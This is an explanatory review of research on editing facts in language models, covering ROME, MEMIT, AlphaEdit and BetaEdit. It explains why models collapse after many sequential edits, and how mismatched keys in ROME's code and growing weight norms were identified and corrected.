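# Whether language models survive many successive knowledge edits

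## How facts are edited, and the first tests of many edits, 2022–2023

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model states about one fact without retraining the model. An editor, the program that makes the change, alters a small share of the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) so that the model gives a new answer to one question and, ideally, keeps its old answers to all others. Editors that do this well for one fact have existed since about 2022, but early results were much worse when a model underwent hundreds or thousands of edits in a row.

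Language models are edited because facts go out of date, deployed models make mistakes that need fixing, and retraining is slow and expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Meta's language model LLaMA, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million. An edit to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters used in many of these experiments, can take about four seconds.

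Researchers test editors in three ways. In single editing, they change one fact, measure the result and restore the original weights before trying the next fact. In batch editing, they compute one weight change that inserts many facts at once. In sequential editing, they make edits one after another to the same model without restoring the weights. Real use would mostly be sequential, since corrections arrive over months and earlier ones need to be kept, but most early papers reported single edits.

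### A layer as a memory

The main editing methods discussed here rely on a particular account of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word position separately and consists mainly of two weight matrices. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that the first matrix holds keys, which each respond to some pattern in the text, and the second holds values, which each favour certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human annotators found a recognisable pattern for every one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the feed-forward layer this way.

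Geva and colleagues also found that a layer combines many memories to make a prediction. A typical input activates hundreds of the layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory that went into it. An editor that rewrites one association therefore changes a matrix that all the others share.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) took a coarser view of the same layer and used it to build an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). When a model that knows the Space Needle is in Seattle reads the last piece of the name "Space Needle", the first half of a feed-forward layer produces a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. The layer's second matrix, W, multiplies k to produce the value, Wk, which carries what the model knows about the Space Needle, including its location,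 to later layers. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor needs to find a value v that leads to "Paris" and change W so that its product with k is v.

They chose this spot based on an experiment they call causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, which spoiled the model's answer, then restored its internal states piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. ROME computes k by averaging the layer's activations for "Space Needle" with many short random texts placed before it. To get v, it keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the vector that makes "Paris" most probable, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

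### The two update rules

What remains is to change W without wrecking everything else in it. Let the matrix K hold the keys of all the associations the layer already stores, and V their values. ROME's derivation assumes that training has left W as the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, which means W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ. Write C for K Kᵀ. The editor now looks for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v holds exactly while the total error on the old associations stays as small as possible. This is a standard constrained least-squares problem, and its solution satisfies

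(W + Δ)C = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to find. Subtracting the equation for the old W leaves ΔC = Λkᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The requirement that k must return v then fixes Λ, and the result is

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first factor, v − Wk, is the difference between the value the layer returns now (Seattle) and the one the edit is meant to produce (Paris). The rest of the formula determines how much the output changes for each input. For a subject with key k′, the output moves by the fraction (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) of that difference. The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle. It is small, but not zero, for a subject whose key has little in common with the Space Needle's after C⁻¹ discounts the directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Every edit therefore slightly changes the layer's output for other facts, and nothing in the formula makes these changes cancel out.

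ROME handles one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues described it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale updating. Their follow-up was meant for scale. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which replaces the exact requirement with a compromise: it minimises the squared error over the old associations and the new ones together. Call the old keys and values K₀ and M₀, the new ones K₁ and M₁, and the current weights W₀. The best compromise satisfies

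(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ

and subtracting the old condition, W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ, gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the same kind of gap as before, now with one column per new fact, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. The Space Needle is one of thousands of columns in K₁. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix should do less harm. On GPT-J it uses six layers. The first makes a sixth of the required change, the second makes a fifth of what is left, and so on until the last makes the rest.

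In this formula, C₀ limits how much an edit changes the original model. Nobody can read the old keys out of a trained model, so MEMIT estimates C₀ by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the layer and recording the keys that appear. It then multiplies the estimate by a constant. A larger constant preserves more of the original model but makes the edits less effective.

C₀ protects the associations the model held before any editing, but not earlier edits. This is not a problem within one batch, because the term K₁K₁ᵀ balances all the new facts against each other. But if an operator edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris today and inserts another batch tomorrow with the same stored C₀, the second update has no term specifically for preserving the Paris edit. It also assumes that the current weights are the best fit to the old associations, which is no longer true after the first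 edit. ROME stores its C in the same way and has the same gap.

### Scoring an edit

Researchers usually test an edited model for three properties. Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Generalization is whether it works on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is whether unrelated facts stay the same. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added a fourth property, portability, which is whether the model can use the new fact in inferences. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France.

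The test facts come mostly from two collections, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE consists of real question-answer pairs. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper, has 21,919 records. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that its target is always false. A false target is a harder test because the model initially gives it a low probability. CounterFact also checks locality on near neighbours of the edited subject, where damage is most likely. zsRE checks locality on unrelated facts picked at random, and Meng and colleagues warned that this check is poor at detecting harm.

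The two collections also differ in what counts as success. On zsRE, the new answer has to be the model's top choice among all possible next words, while on CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old answer. If an edited model gives the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 3%, the old answer, "Seattle", 1%, and a comma most of the rest, the edit succeeds on CounterFact but fails on zsRE. For the same reason, a model that produces only random noise should score about 50% on CounterFact, while its top-choice accuracy would be close to zero.

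Locality is also measured in different ways, so a 27 on one scale can be as good as a 99 on another. Meng and colleagues score it on zsRE as the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly, which is low even for an undamaged GPT-J. Yao and colleagues count how often the answer is the same as before the edit, right or wrong, so an undamaged model scores 100.

### Ten thousand edits in one batch

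By these measures, a single ROME edit works well. On CounterFact with GPT-J, Meng and colleagues reported efficacy of 99.9 and generalization of 99.1, while specificity fell from 83.0 to 78.9. The MEMIT paper then tested editing 10,000 facts. Its zsRE test compared four methods, including ordinary fine-tuning (brief further training) and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning step into a more targeted weight change.

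| 10,000 zsRE edits on GPT-J | How the edits went in | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | together | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | together | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | one at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | together | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

MEMIT inserted nearly all the facts and barely reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. After ROME's edits, GPT-J answered about one in a hundred unrelated questions correctly, down from more than one in four, and it did worse on the edited facts than it had before editing.

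MEMIT also had the best overall score on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues tested each editor with 1 to 10,000 edits. ROME did well up to 10 edits but was degrading by 32. MEND began to decline at 6 edits and had lost all its efficacy before 1,000. At 10,000 edits, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy and 88.6 for generalization. Specificity fell from 83.5 before editing to 73.7, so the edits did moderate harm to neighbouring facts. Results were similar on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

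After 10,000 edits, ROME scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2, which is what coin-flipping would produce. The collapse in specificity on zsRE suggests that the edited model was performing roughly at chance, not that half the edits had worked. The fine-tuning results also show that a model can score well on some measures despite serious damage. Fine-tuning had the highest CounterFact efficacy, at 99.4, but its fluency score, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 622 to 294. The paper calls this complete generation failure.

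MEMIT made its 10,000 edits in one large change to a fresh model, the case its formula is right for, while ROME made 10,000 changes in a row. Because the experiment varied the editor and the schedule together and never ran MEMIT sequentially, it can't show whether MEMIT survives successive edits better than ROME.

### The first long sequences

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2021) had already found signs that the schedule of edits mattered. They applied ten updates in a row before measuring, using an editor of the same general kind as MEND. On zsRE, the success rate of an editor trained on single updates fell from 94.3% for one update to 0.1% for ten. Training the editor on runs of ten raised success to 87.6%, but the model then kept only 47% of its other answers.

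Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, defined sequential editing as a task and measured how many past edits the model still gets right at the end of the run, which papers on single edits had no need to measure. On a small question-answering model, after about 139 edits on average, MEND had kept none of its edits and none of the model's original test accuracy. They attribute this to MEND's second network learning to edit the original weights, while each edit moves the model further from them. When they instead fine-tuned all the weights, with a penalty for changing other outputs, each of the 2,821 edits worked when it was made and the model kept 97% of its test accuracy, but only 14% of the edits still worked at the end. Their own method freezes the original weights and adds one new neuron for each wrong word or piece of a word in an answer. It kept 97% of its 2,308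 edits.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested a harder kind of edit, replacing whole invented sentences in biographies with true ones from Wikipedia. After 1,392 sequential ROME edits, GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary web text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) had risen from 15.98 to 30.28, and the model had barely learned the replacement sentences. Plain fine-tuning raised perplexity to about 1,449. With GRACE, their own editor, which stores corrections outside the weights, it was 15.84. This is a harsh test of ROME, which was not designed to insert whole sentences, but the rise in perplexity still shows that the edits damaged the model's handling of ordinary text.

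The first broad comparison under common conditions was the survey by Yao and colleagues, and it did run MEMIT both ways. In batches of up to 1,000 facts, MEMIT's reliability and generalization held, and locality dropped at the largest size. In sequence the picture changed:

- ROME did well up to 10 edits and had degraded by 100.
- MEND worked for one edit and had declined badly by 10.
- MEMIT lost performance beyond 100 edits, less steeply than ROME.
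- SERAC, which keeps its edits in an external memory, and Huang and colleagues' Transformer-Patcher stayed generally stable.

The MEMIT result matters most here because the editor is the same for batch and sequential edits. MEMIT could insert 1,000 facts together but ran into trouble with far fewer when they came one after another. The number of facts an editor can insert at once is therefore no guide to how many successive edits a model can withstand.

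Yao and colleagues attributed the decline to drift: as edits accumulate, the model moves further from its original state. This fits the stability of methods that leave the weights unchanged. It also fits the algebra of ROME and MEMIT, which keep using statistics from the original model after edits have changed it. But Yao and colleagues offered drift as an interpretation of their curves and did not test it separately. It also leaves open how much drift is too much, and whether drift grows evenly with each edit or in jumps. In 2024 researchers did find jumps, reporting models that collapsed suddenly, some of them after a single edit.

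## The failures reported in 2024: slow decay and sudden collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested MEMIT by editing one fact at a time, which the MEMIT paper had not done. It tested ROME the same way on the same two models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. The ROME tests used four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts each. The MEMIT test on GPT-J used 2,000 facts, extending one of the ROME samples. No subject appeared twice in a ROME sample, so later edits should not have disturbed earlier ones.

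They left out zsRE because edits in question form often failed to carry over to statements. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer, 1904, to a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth, but it still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a day in 1869. About 70% of successful zsRE edits failed this way.

As edits accumulated, the researchers checked whether the newest edit worked, how many earlier edits the model had lost, and how well it did on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks were judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases, drawing inferences and recognising acceptable sentences. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had tested edited models on ordinary tasks like these.

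### Two phases

With ROME, almost all of the first hundred or more edits worked when they were made. But over the same period the neighbourhood score (CounterFact's measure of locality) fell steadily, the model lost a slowly growing share of its earlier edits, and its GLUE scores slipped. Gupta and colleagues call this phase gradual forgetting.

Then the model collapsed, losing nearly all its earlier edits at once. Its GLUE scores dropped to zero, and further edits began to fail. GPT-J completed a prompt about the channel that aired *The Tonight Show* by repeating "CBS" dozens of times, and one about the language of Kentucky by repeating "Finnish".

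ROME collapsed after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and around 4,000 on GPT-2 XL, although GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases well before that. MEMIT also lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but its new edits succeeded less reliably. Of the two comparison methods, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes never collapsed suddenly but kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time, and MEND had lost all of its edits before the hundredth.

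The researchers also tracked how far the edited layer's weights had moved from their original values. The distance grew slowly and then jumped, and the jumps coincided with the bursts of forgetting. The researchers suggest that layers trained together depend on each other, so a layer that has drifted too far produces output that later layers can't use. If so, collapse would occur when many small changes add up to push the layer past a threshold.

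Gupta and colleagues' next experiment showed that models edited with ROME can collapse without accumulated drift. They took the edits at which models had collapsed and applied each one to a fresh model as its first edit. The model still collapsed. These edits, which they named disabling edits, moved the layer by 3.339×10⁻⁴ on average, about 400 times as far as normal edits (8.156×10⁻⁷). A test of efficacy alone would miss them because the edits themselves succeed. With MEMIT, the fact that had preceded collapse did no such harm when it was edited first, so accumulated drift remains a possible explanation for MEMIT's collapse.

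Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, independently saw both kinds of failure in runs of 1,024 edits on the same two models. They measured damage by making an edit, reversing it with a second edit, and checking how far the weights ended up from where they had started. With ROME, damage built up slowly and occasionally spiked, until the weight norm of the edited layer was hundreds of times its original value. When they repeated the run without the facts that caused the spikes, the spikes disappeared and total damage was much smaller, but it still grew with every edit, and performance still declined. Removing disabling edits would therefore not stop the slow decay.

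Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured the decline on a wider set of abilities. They used four editors to apply zsRE facts to three models (GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2), then tested the models on eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarisation and dialogue. Scores fluctuated but trended downward as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, which alters the individual neurons it links to a fact, reduced scores to nearly zero. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit changed 20% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits 73% of the entries had changed by that much.

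### One edit in 258

To find out how common disabling edits are, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh model. Running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken far too long, so they counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. In a separate check, higher perplexity went with lower task scores. ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL with 77 of the 21,919 edits, GPT-J with 85 and Llama2-7b with 21. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and lowered its score on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 75% to 52%, about the same as guessing.

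Earlier papers had missed this for two reasons. Eighty-five cases in 21,919 are too few to show up in an average, and the usual measure of locality doesn't reliably detect collapse. Yang and colleagues report one GPT-2 XL edit that had a perfect locality score but raised perplexity to 6,275, and another that scored zero on locality but left perplexity normal.

These counts can be used to predict when sequential runs should collapse, though neither paper does this. For GPT-J, 85 disabling edits in 21,919 is about one in 258. If facts arrive in random order, the chance of avoiding all disabling edits is (1 − 1/258)ⁿ after n edits. That is about 68% for 100 edits and 2% for 1,000, and half of all runs would hit one by the 179th edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli saw ROME collapse after between 100 and 1,000 edits, which is roughly the expected range, though the sample that lasted to 1,000 was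 lucky. The sudden failures therefore look like the result of a small chance of collapse at each edit.

In nearly all the facts that disable GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is one common word at the very start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the", with FIFA as the new answer. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 facts of this type, and 469 of them collapsed GPT-2 XL when edited in with ROME. That is about one in three, compared with one in 285 for CounterFact as a whole. Anyone who knew the pattern and could choose the edits could therefore break a model on purpose, a risk that Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had raised.

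The three models' disabling facts overlap, and there are 107 distinct facts in total. Yang and colleagues edited each model with these 107 facts in sequence, and separately with 107 normal facts. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b, with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Llama2-7b after 107 sequential edits | Perplexity, normal facts | LAMBADA, normal facts | Perplexity, hard facts | LAMBADA, hard facts |
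|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 37 | 68.1% | 37 | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 0.0% | 2,120 | 0.0% |
| MEND | 44,600 | 0.0% | 40,700 | 0.0% |
| ROME | 38 | 67.3% | 119 billion | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 49.2% | 68,500 | 0.0% |

Editing normal facts with ROME barely harmed the model, but editing hard ones made it collapse. MEMIT did moderate harm even with normal facts. It also made the model collapse on the hard sequence, although none of the hard facts caused a collapse when edited alone with MEMIT. Across all three models, nearly every editing method caused a collapse in fewer than 60 edits on the hard facts. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, but only 23 of its 107 edits worked.

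ROME's harmless run of edits on normal facts is hard to reconcile with a later result. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used ROME to insert CounterFact facts into Llama2-7b. The model's score on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 45.9% before editing to 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.07% after 100. Guessing would score 25%, so after 100 edits the model was no longer producing usable answers. With MEMIT, the model still scored 44.3% after 100 edits but reached zero by 500.

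Li and colleagues could have drawn a disabling edit by chance, but this is unlikely. At Llama2-7b's rate of 21 disabling edits in 21,919, a random run of 100 has about a 9% chance of containing one, and Mistral-7B also declined in much the same way. The two papers also report conflicting results for MEND, which ruined Llama2-7b within 107 edits in Yang and colleagues' test but left its MMLU score unchanged after 1,000 in Li and colleagues'. This conflict seems likely to come from different editor settings, which Li and colleagues warn can change results considerably. A single figure for how many edits Llama2-7b can survive would therefore mean little.

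### Two keys in one formula

Two groups independently traced disabling edits to the same mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The formula uses one key for the subject, the average over randomly prefixed texts. The code used this averaged key in some places and, in others, the key from the bare prompt. Write k̄ for the averaged key and kᵤ for the unprefixed one. As Gupta and colleagues reconstruct it, the code computed

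Δ = (v − Wkᵤ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵤ)

For most facts the two keys are similar, so the mismatch does little harm. When they point in very different directions, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

For example, suppose the keys are two-dimensional and C is the identity matrix, so that it drops out. Suppose also that the averaged key is (3, 0) and the gap v − Wkᵤ between the wanted and current output has length 1. The size of the update is then 3 divided by the dot product of (3, 0) and the unprefixed key.

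- If the unprefixed key is also (3, 0), the dot product is 9 and the update has size 0.33.
- If the unprefixed key is (0.01, 2), the dot product is 0.03 and the update has size 100.

Both updates shift the output for their own unprefixed key by exactly 1, as intended, which is why a disabling edit passes its own test. But for an unrelated subject whose key is (1, 1), the small update shifts the output by 0.33 and the large one shifts it by 100. The large update will similarly disrupt the output for almost any text that passes through the layer.

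Measurements in GPT-2 XL fit this pattern. The denominator averaged 0.04 for disabling edits and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerator was only about twice as large for disabling edits. These figures imply that disabling edits produce updates roughly 500 times the normal size, close to the factor of 400 that Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had measured.

Single-word subjects are dangerous at the start of a prompt because these models process each token (a word or piece of a word) using only that token and those before it, so the first token has no other context. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the keys of first tokens lie close together, far from those of later tokens. Averaged keys come from texts in which the subject is never first, so for these subjects the averaged and unprefixed keys lie far apart. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the problem prompts, the subjects' keys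 fell among the normal ones.

Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid this problem because their software places a special marker before every input, so the subject is never the first token. When the marker was removed, they collapsed too. The 21 facts that disabled Llama2-7b are different. Their subjects end in a full stop ("Call Cobbs, Jr."), and Yang and colleagues did not explain why they cause collapse. The subject's position probably also explains why GPT-J did not collapse when Yang's group edited it with zsRE. The prompts in zsRE are questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", which rarely begin with the subject.

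Correcting the keys removes the collapse without changing which layer is edited, so the choice of layer can't be what makes an edit disabling. This rules out another explanation, from Hu and colleagues, that ROME always edits the same layer while the facts behind the spikes are stored in earlier layers.

### Consistent keys and the bare prompt

Both groups corrected the problem by using the averaged key throughout. Gupta and colleagues call the result r-ROME, and Yang and colleagues call theirs C-ROME. For the facts whose edits had disabled GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after an edit dropped from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model.

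The corrected editor no longer breaks the model, but on these facts it usually fails to make the edit. In the example, the update with consistent keys has size 0.33 and shifts the output by the full 1 for (3, 0) but by only 0.0033 for the unprefixed key (0.01, 2), so the model still gives its old answer to the bare prompt. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that C-ROME's efficacy on the disabling facts was 5.19% for GPT-2 XL and 30.59% for GPT-J, compared with over 90% on normal facts.

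Their remedy was to put random text before the prompt when using the edited model. This moves the subject's key back towards (3, 0), where the update works, and efficacy rose to 100% on both models. Success on paraphrased prompts stayed low, at 17% for GPT-2 XL and 33% for GPT-J. The disabling facts are too rare to affect averages much. Over 5,000 single edits on GPT-J, r-ROME's efficacy was 99.74, against 99.92 for the original code.

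The diagnosis has since held up on new cases, though only a few. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) tested three ROME edits on GPT-2 XL that the earlier papers had not examined. An edit placing China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised perplexity about fifty-fold. Neither an edit to "Sri Lanka", which came first but is longer than one token, nor an edit to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt did similar damage. The China edit was harmless when made with r-ROME.

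### After the fix

Gupta and colleagues then ran 5,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on GPT-J. They also tried p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key throughout.

| 5,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME, each edit on a fresh model | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 |
| r-ROME, each edit on a fresh model | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 |
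| Original ROME, in sequence | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 |
| p-ROME, in sequence | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 |

If one edit in 258 is disabling, a random run of this length would contain about 19 disabling edits, so the original ROME code would almost certainly have collapsed during it. r-ROME completed the run without a sudden collapse and with nearly all its edits in place, which is strong evidence that the mixed keys caused ROME's sudden failures.

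The fix didn't stop edits from damaging neighbouring facts. r-ROME's neighbourhood score fell from 80.62 with single edits to 59.52 after 5,000 in sequence. Chance is about 50, so it lost more than two-thirds of its margin over chance. p-ROME kept more of its edits than r-ROME but ended up close to chance on neighbouring facts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that r-ROME's updates keep growing and that performance on ordinary tasks still declines at scale.

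The correction also does not explain MEMIT's collapse at around 1,400 edits, which no single edit could reproduce. Yang and colleagues explicitly left collapse from accumulated edits to later work. *ALOE* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT still lose almost all their efficacy over long runs of edits on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both survive on Qwen3-8B, though ROME has very poor locality there. In November 2026, when *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) appeared, researchers were still working out why damage builds up over sequential edits.

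## Why damage accumulates, and editors redesigned to prevent it, 2024–2026

Correcting ROME's keys ended its sudden collapses, but edits kept enlarging the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked one of the matrices that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. Its weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rose from 105.5 before editing to 5,590 after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in rounds of 100. After 10,000 edits it was 20,947, almost all of it due to the edits rather than the original weights.

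Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, traced the damage to two causes. The search for the new value v tends to push the layer's activations further than the edit requires, and repeated changes to the matrix make its norm grow. They addressed the first with Most-Probable Early Stopping, which, as its name suggests, ends the search once the new answer is the most probable one, and the second with an explicit limit on the norm. With both in place, locate-then-edit methods scaled to 10,000 edits and took 42–61% less time.

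### How the norm feeds on itself

The two causes can reinforce each other, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. They simplified ROME's update by treating all key directions alike, so that an edit changes the matrix by (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖². Here v_old is the value the layer returned for the key k before the edit. This update changes only how the matrix treats inputs along k. That part of the matrix contributed ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖² to the squared norm and now contributes ‖v_new‖²/‖k‖², so

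‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. In the measurements, both vectors got longer as the matrix grew, and the new one lengthened faster. On average, each edit then multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1, so the norm grows exponentially. This result depends on the measured relations as well as the update rule.

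In MEMIT runs on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line, as predicted. But growth can't stay exponential for long. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-J run, the norm rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold over the next 8,000. An exponential seems to fit the norm's growth better before the model collapses than afterward.

To break the loop, Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescale every new value to the typical length of new values in the unedited model. If the matrix's norm grows, v_old gets longer but v_new does not, so the next edits tend to shrink the norm again.

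Earlier remedies trimmed each update after the editor had computed it. RECT, which Gu, Xu and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on general abilities, sets the smaller entries of the update to zero. PRUNE limits the matrix's condition number, a measure of how much the matrix can magnify small disturbances. Neither controls the length of the value, so the loop can continue. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that adding either method to an editor that ignores past edits postponed LLaMA3-8B's collapse by only a few hundred edits.

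### AlphaEdit and its leak

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restricted the direction of an edit instead of its size. MEMIT looks for a compromise between new facts and old ones. AlphaEdit requires that the change Δ satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys of the facts to preserve. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer returns exactly what it did before for every one of those keys, however large the edit is. The method has four steps:

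1. Run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model to collect K₀, and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the preserved keys use that direction.
3. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and put the rest in a matrix Û. The projection P = ÛÛᵀ then removes from a key everything except the directions that preserved keys hardly use.
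4. Look for a change of the form ΔP that gives the new facts their values, while penalising both the size of the change and its effect on Kₚ, the keys of earlier edits.

With R again standing for the gap between wanted and current values, the solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The term KₚKₚᵀ, which MEMIT's formula lacks, protects earlier edits.

Suppose keys are two-dimensional and every preserved key lies along (1, 0). P then keeps only the second coordinate. An edit for the key (3, 4) changes the layer's output for any key in proportion to that key's second coordinate, so the output for (1, 0) doesn't change.

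Fang and colleagues tested this with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On CounterFact with LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for efficacy and 67.9 for specificity, while MEMIT scored 65.7 and 51.6. The unedited model's specificity was 89.5, so even AlphaEdit damaged neighbouring facts. On zsRE, efficacy was 94.5 for AlphaEdit, 86.1 for RECT and 34.6 for MEMIT, which suggests that trimming helps over a run of only 20 updates.

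The guarantee that ΔK₀ = 0 does not hold exactly in practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found in *BetaEdit* that preserved keys use every direction at least a little, so no direction is completely free, and the cut-off just treats small eigenvalues as zero. In the example, a preserved key might really be (1, 0.02). An edit that moves the output for (3, 4) by 1 then moves the output for this key by 0.005. That is negligible once, but 2,000 such shifts in the same direction add up to 10. Liu, Liu and Li measured the total change in the layer's output for preserved keys over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B. It kept growing under AlphaEdit and was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

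BetaEdit adds MEMIT's penalty for disturbing preserved facts back into the projected problem. It also recomputes the projection P every 1,000 edits so that it avoids directions used by earlier edits as well. In the tests, edits were made one at a time, and an edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. By 5,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero on LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-4B but still 95.9 on GPT-J. After 10,000, BetaEdit scored 73.2, 78.5 and 86.0 on the three models. On LLaMA3-8B its specificity was 10.2, less than half the unedited model's 21.8.

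Protecting earlier edits also protected general abilities. After 2,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B scored 59.8 on MMLU when the editor accounted for past edits and 10.0 when it didn't. Liu, Liu and Li attribute this to overlap between keys, which makes changes add up in shared directions when each edit is computed without regard to the others. A penalty on disturbing past edits steers each new change away from those directions, which keeps the total change to the matrix smaller. Their proof assumes that edits don't conflict, which is reasonable for CounterFact and zsRE because each fact has a different subject. When they attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on LLaMA3-8B fell to 54.7 after 300 edits and to zero by 2,000, even with the penalty. Real corrections often concern the same subject more than once, so the standard test sets may overstate how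 well these editors work.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and matched AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, however, efficacy was at chance on all four models they tested. By 10,000 edits, it had risen to 97.8 on GPT-J and 69.4 on Llama3-8B but was still at chance on GPT2-XL and Llama3.2-3B.

They left open whether GPT-J's recovery was real. The dip before it may be the artifact, since GPT-J scored 95.9 on a stricter measure after 5,000 edits in Liu, Liu and Li's run. Llama3-8B's decline is better supported. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and Zhang and colleagues' separate run ended with similarly poor generalization (56.9, compared with 60.8 here).

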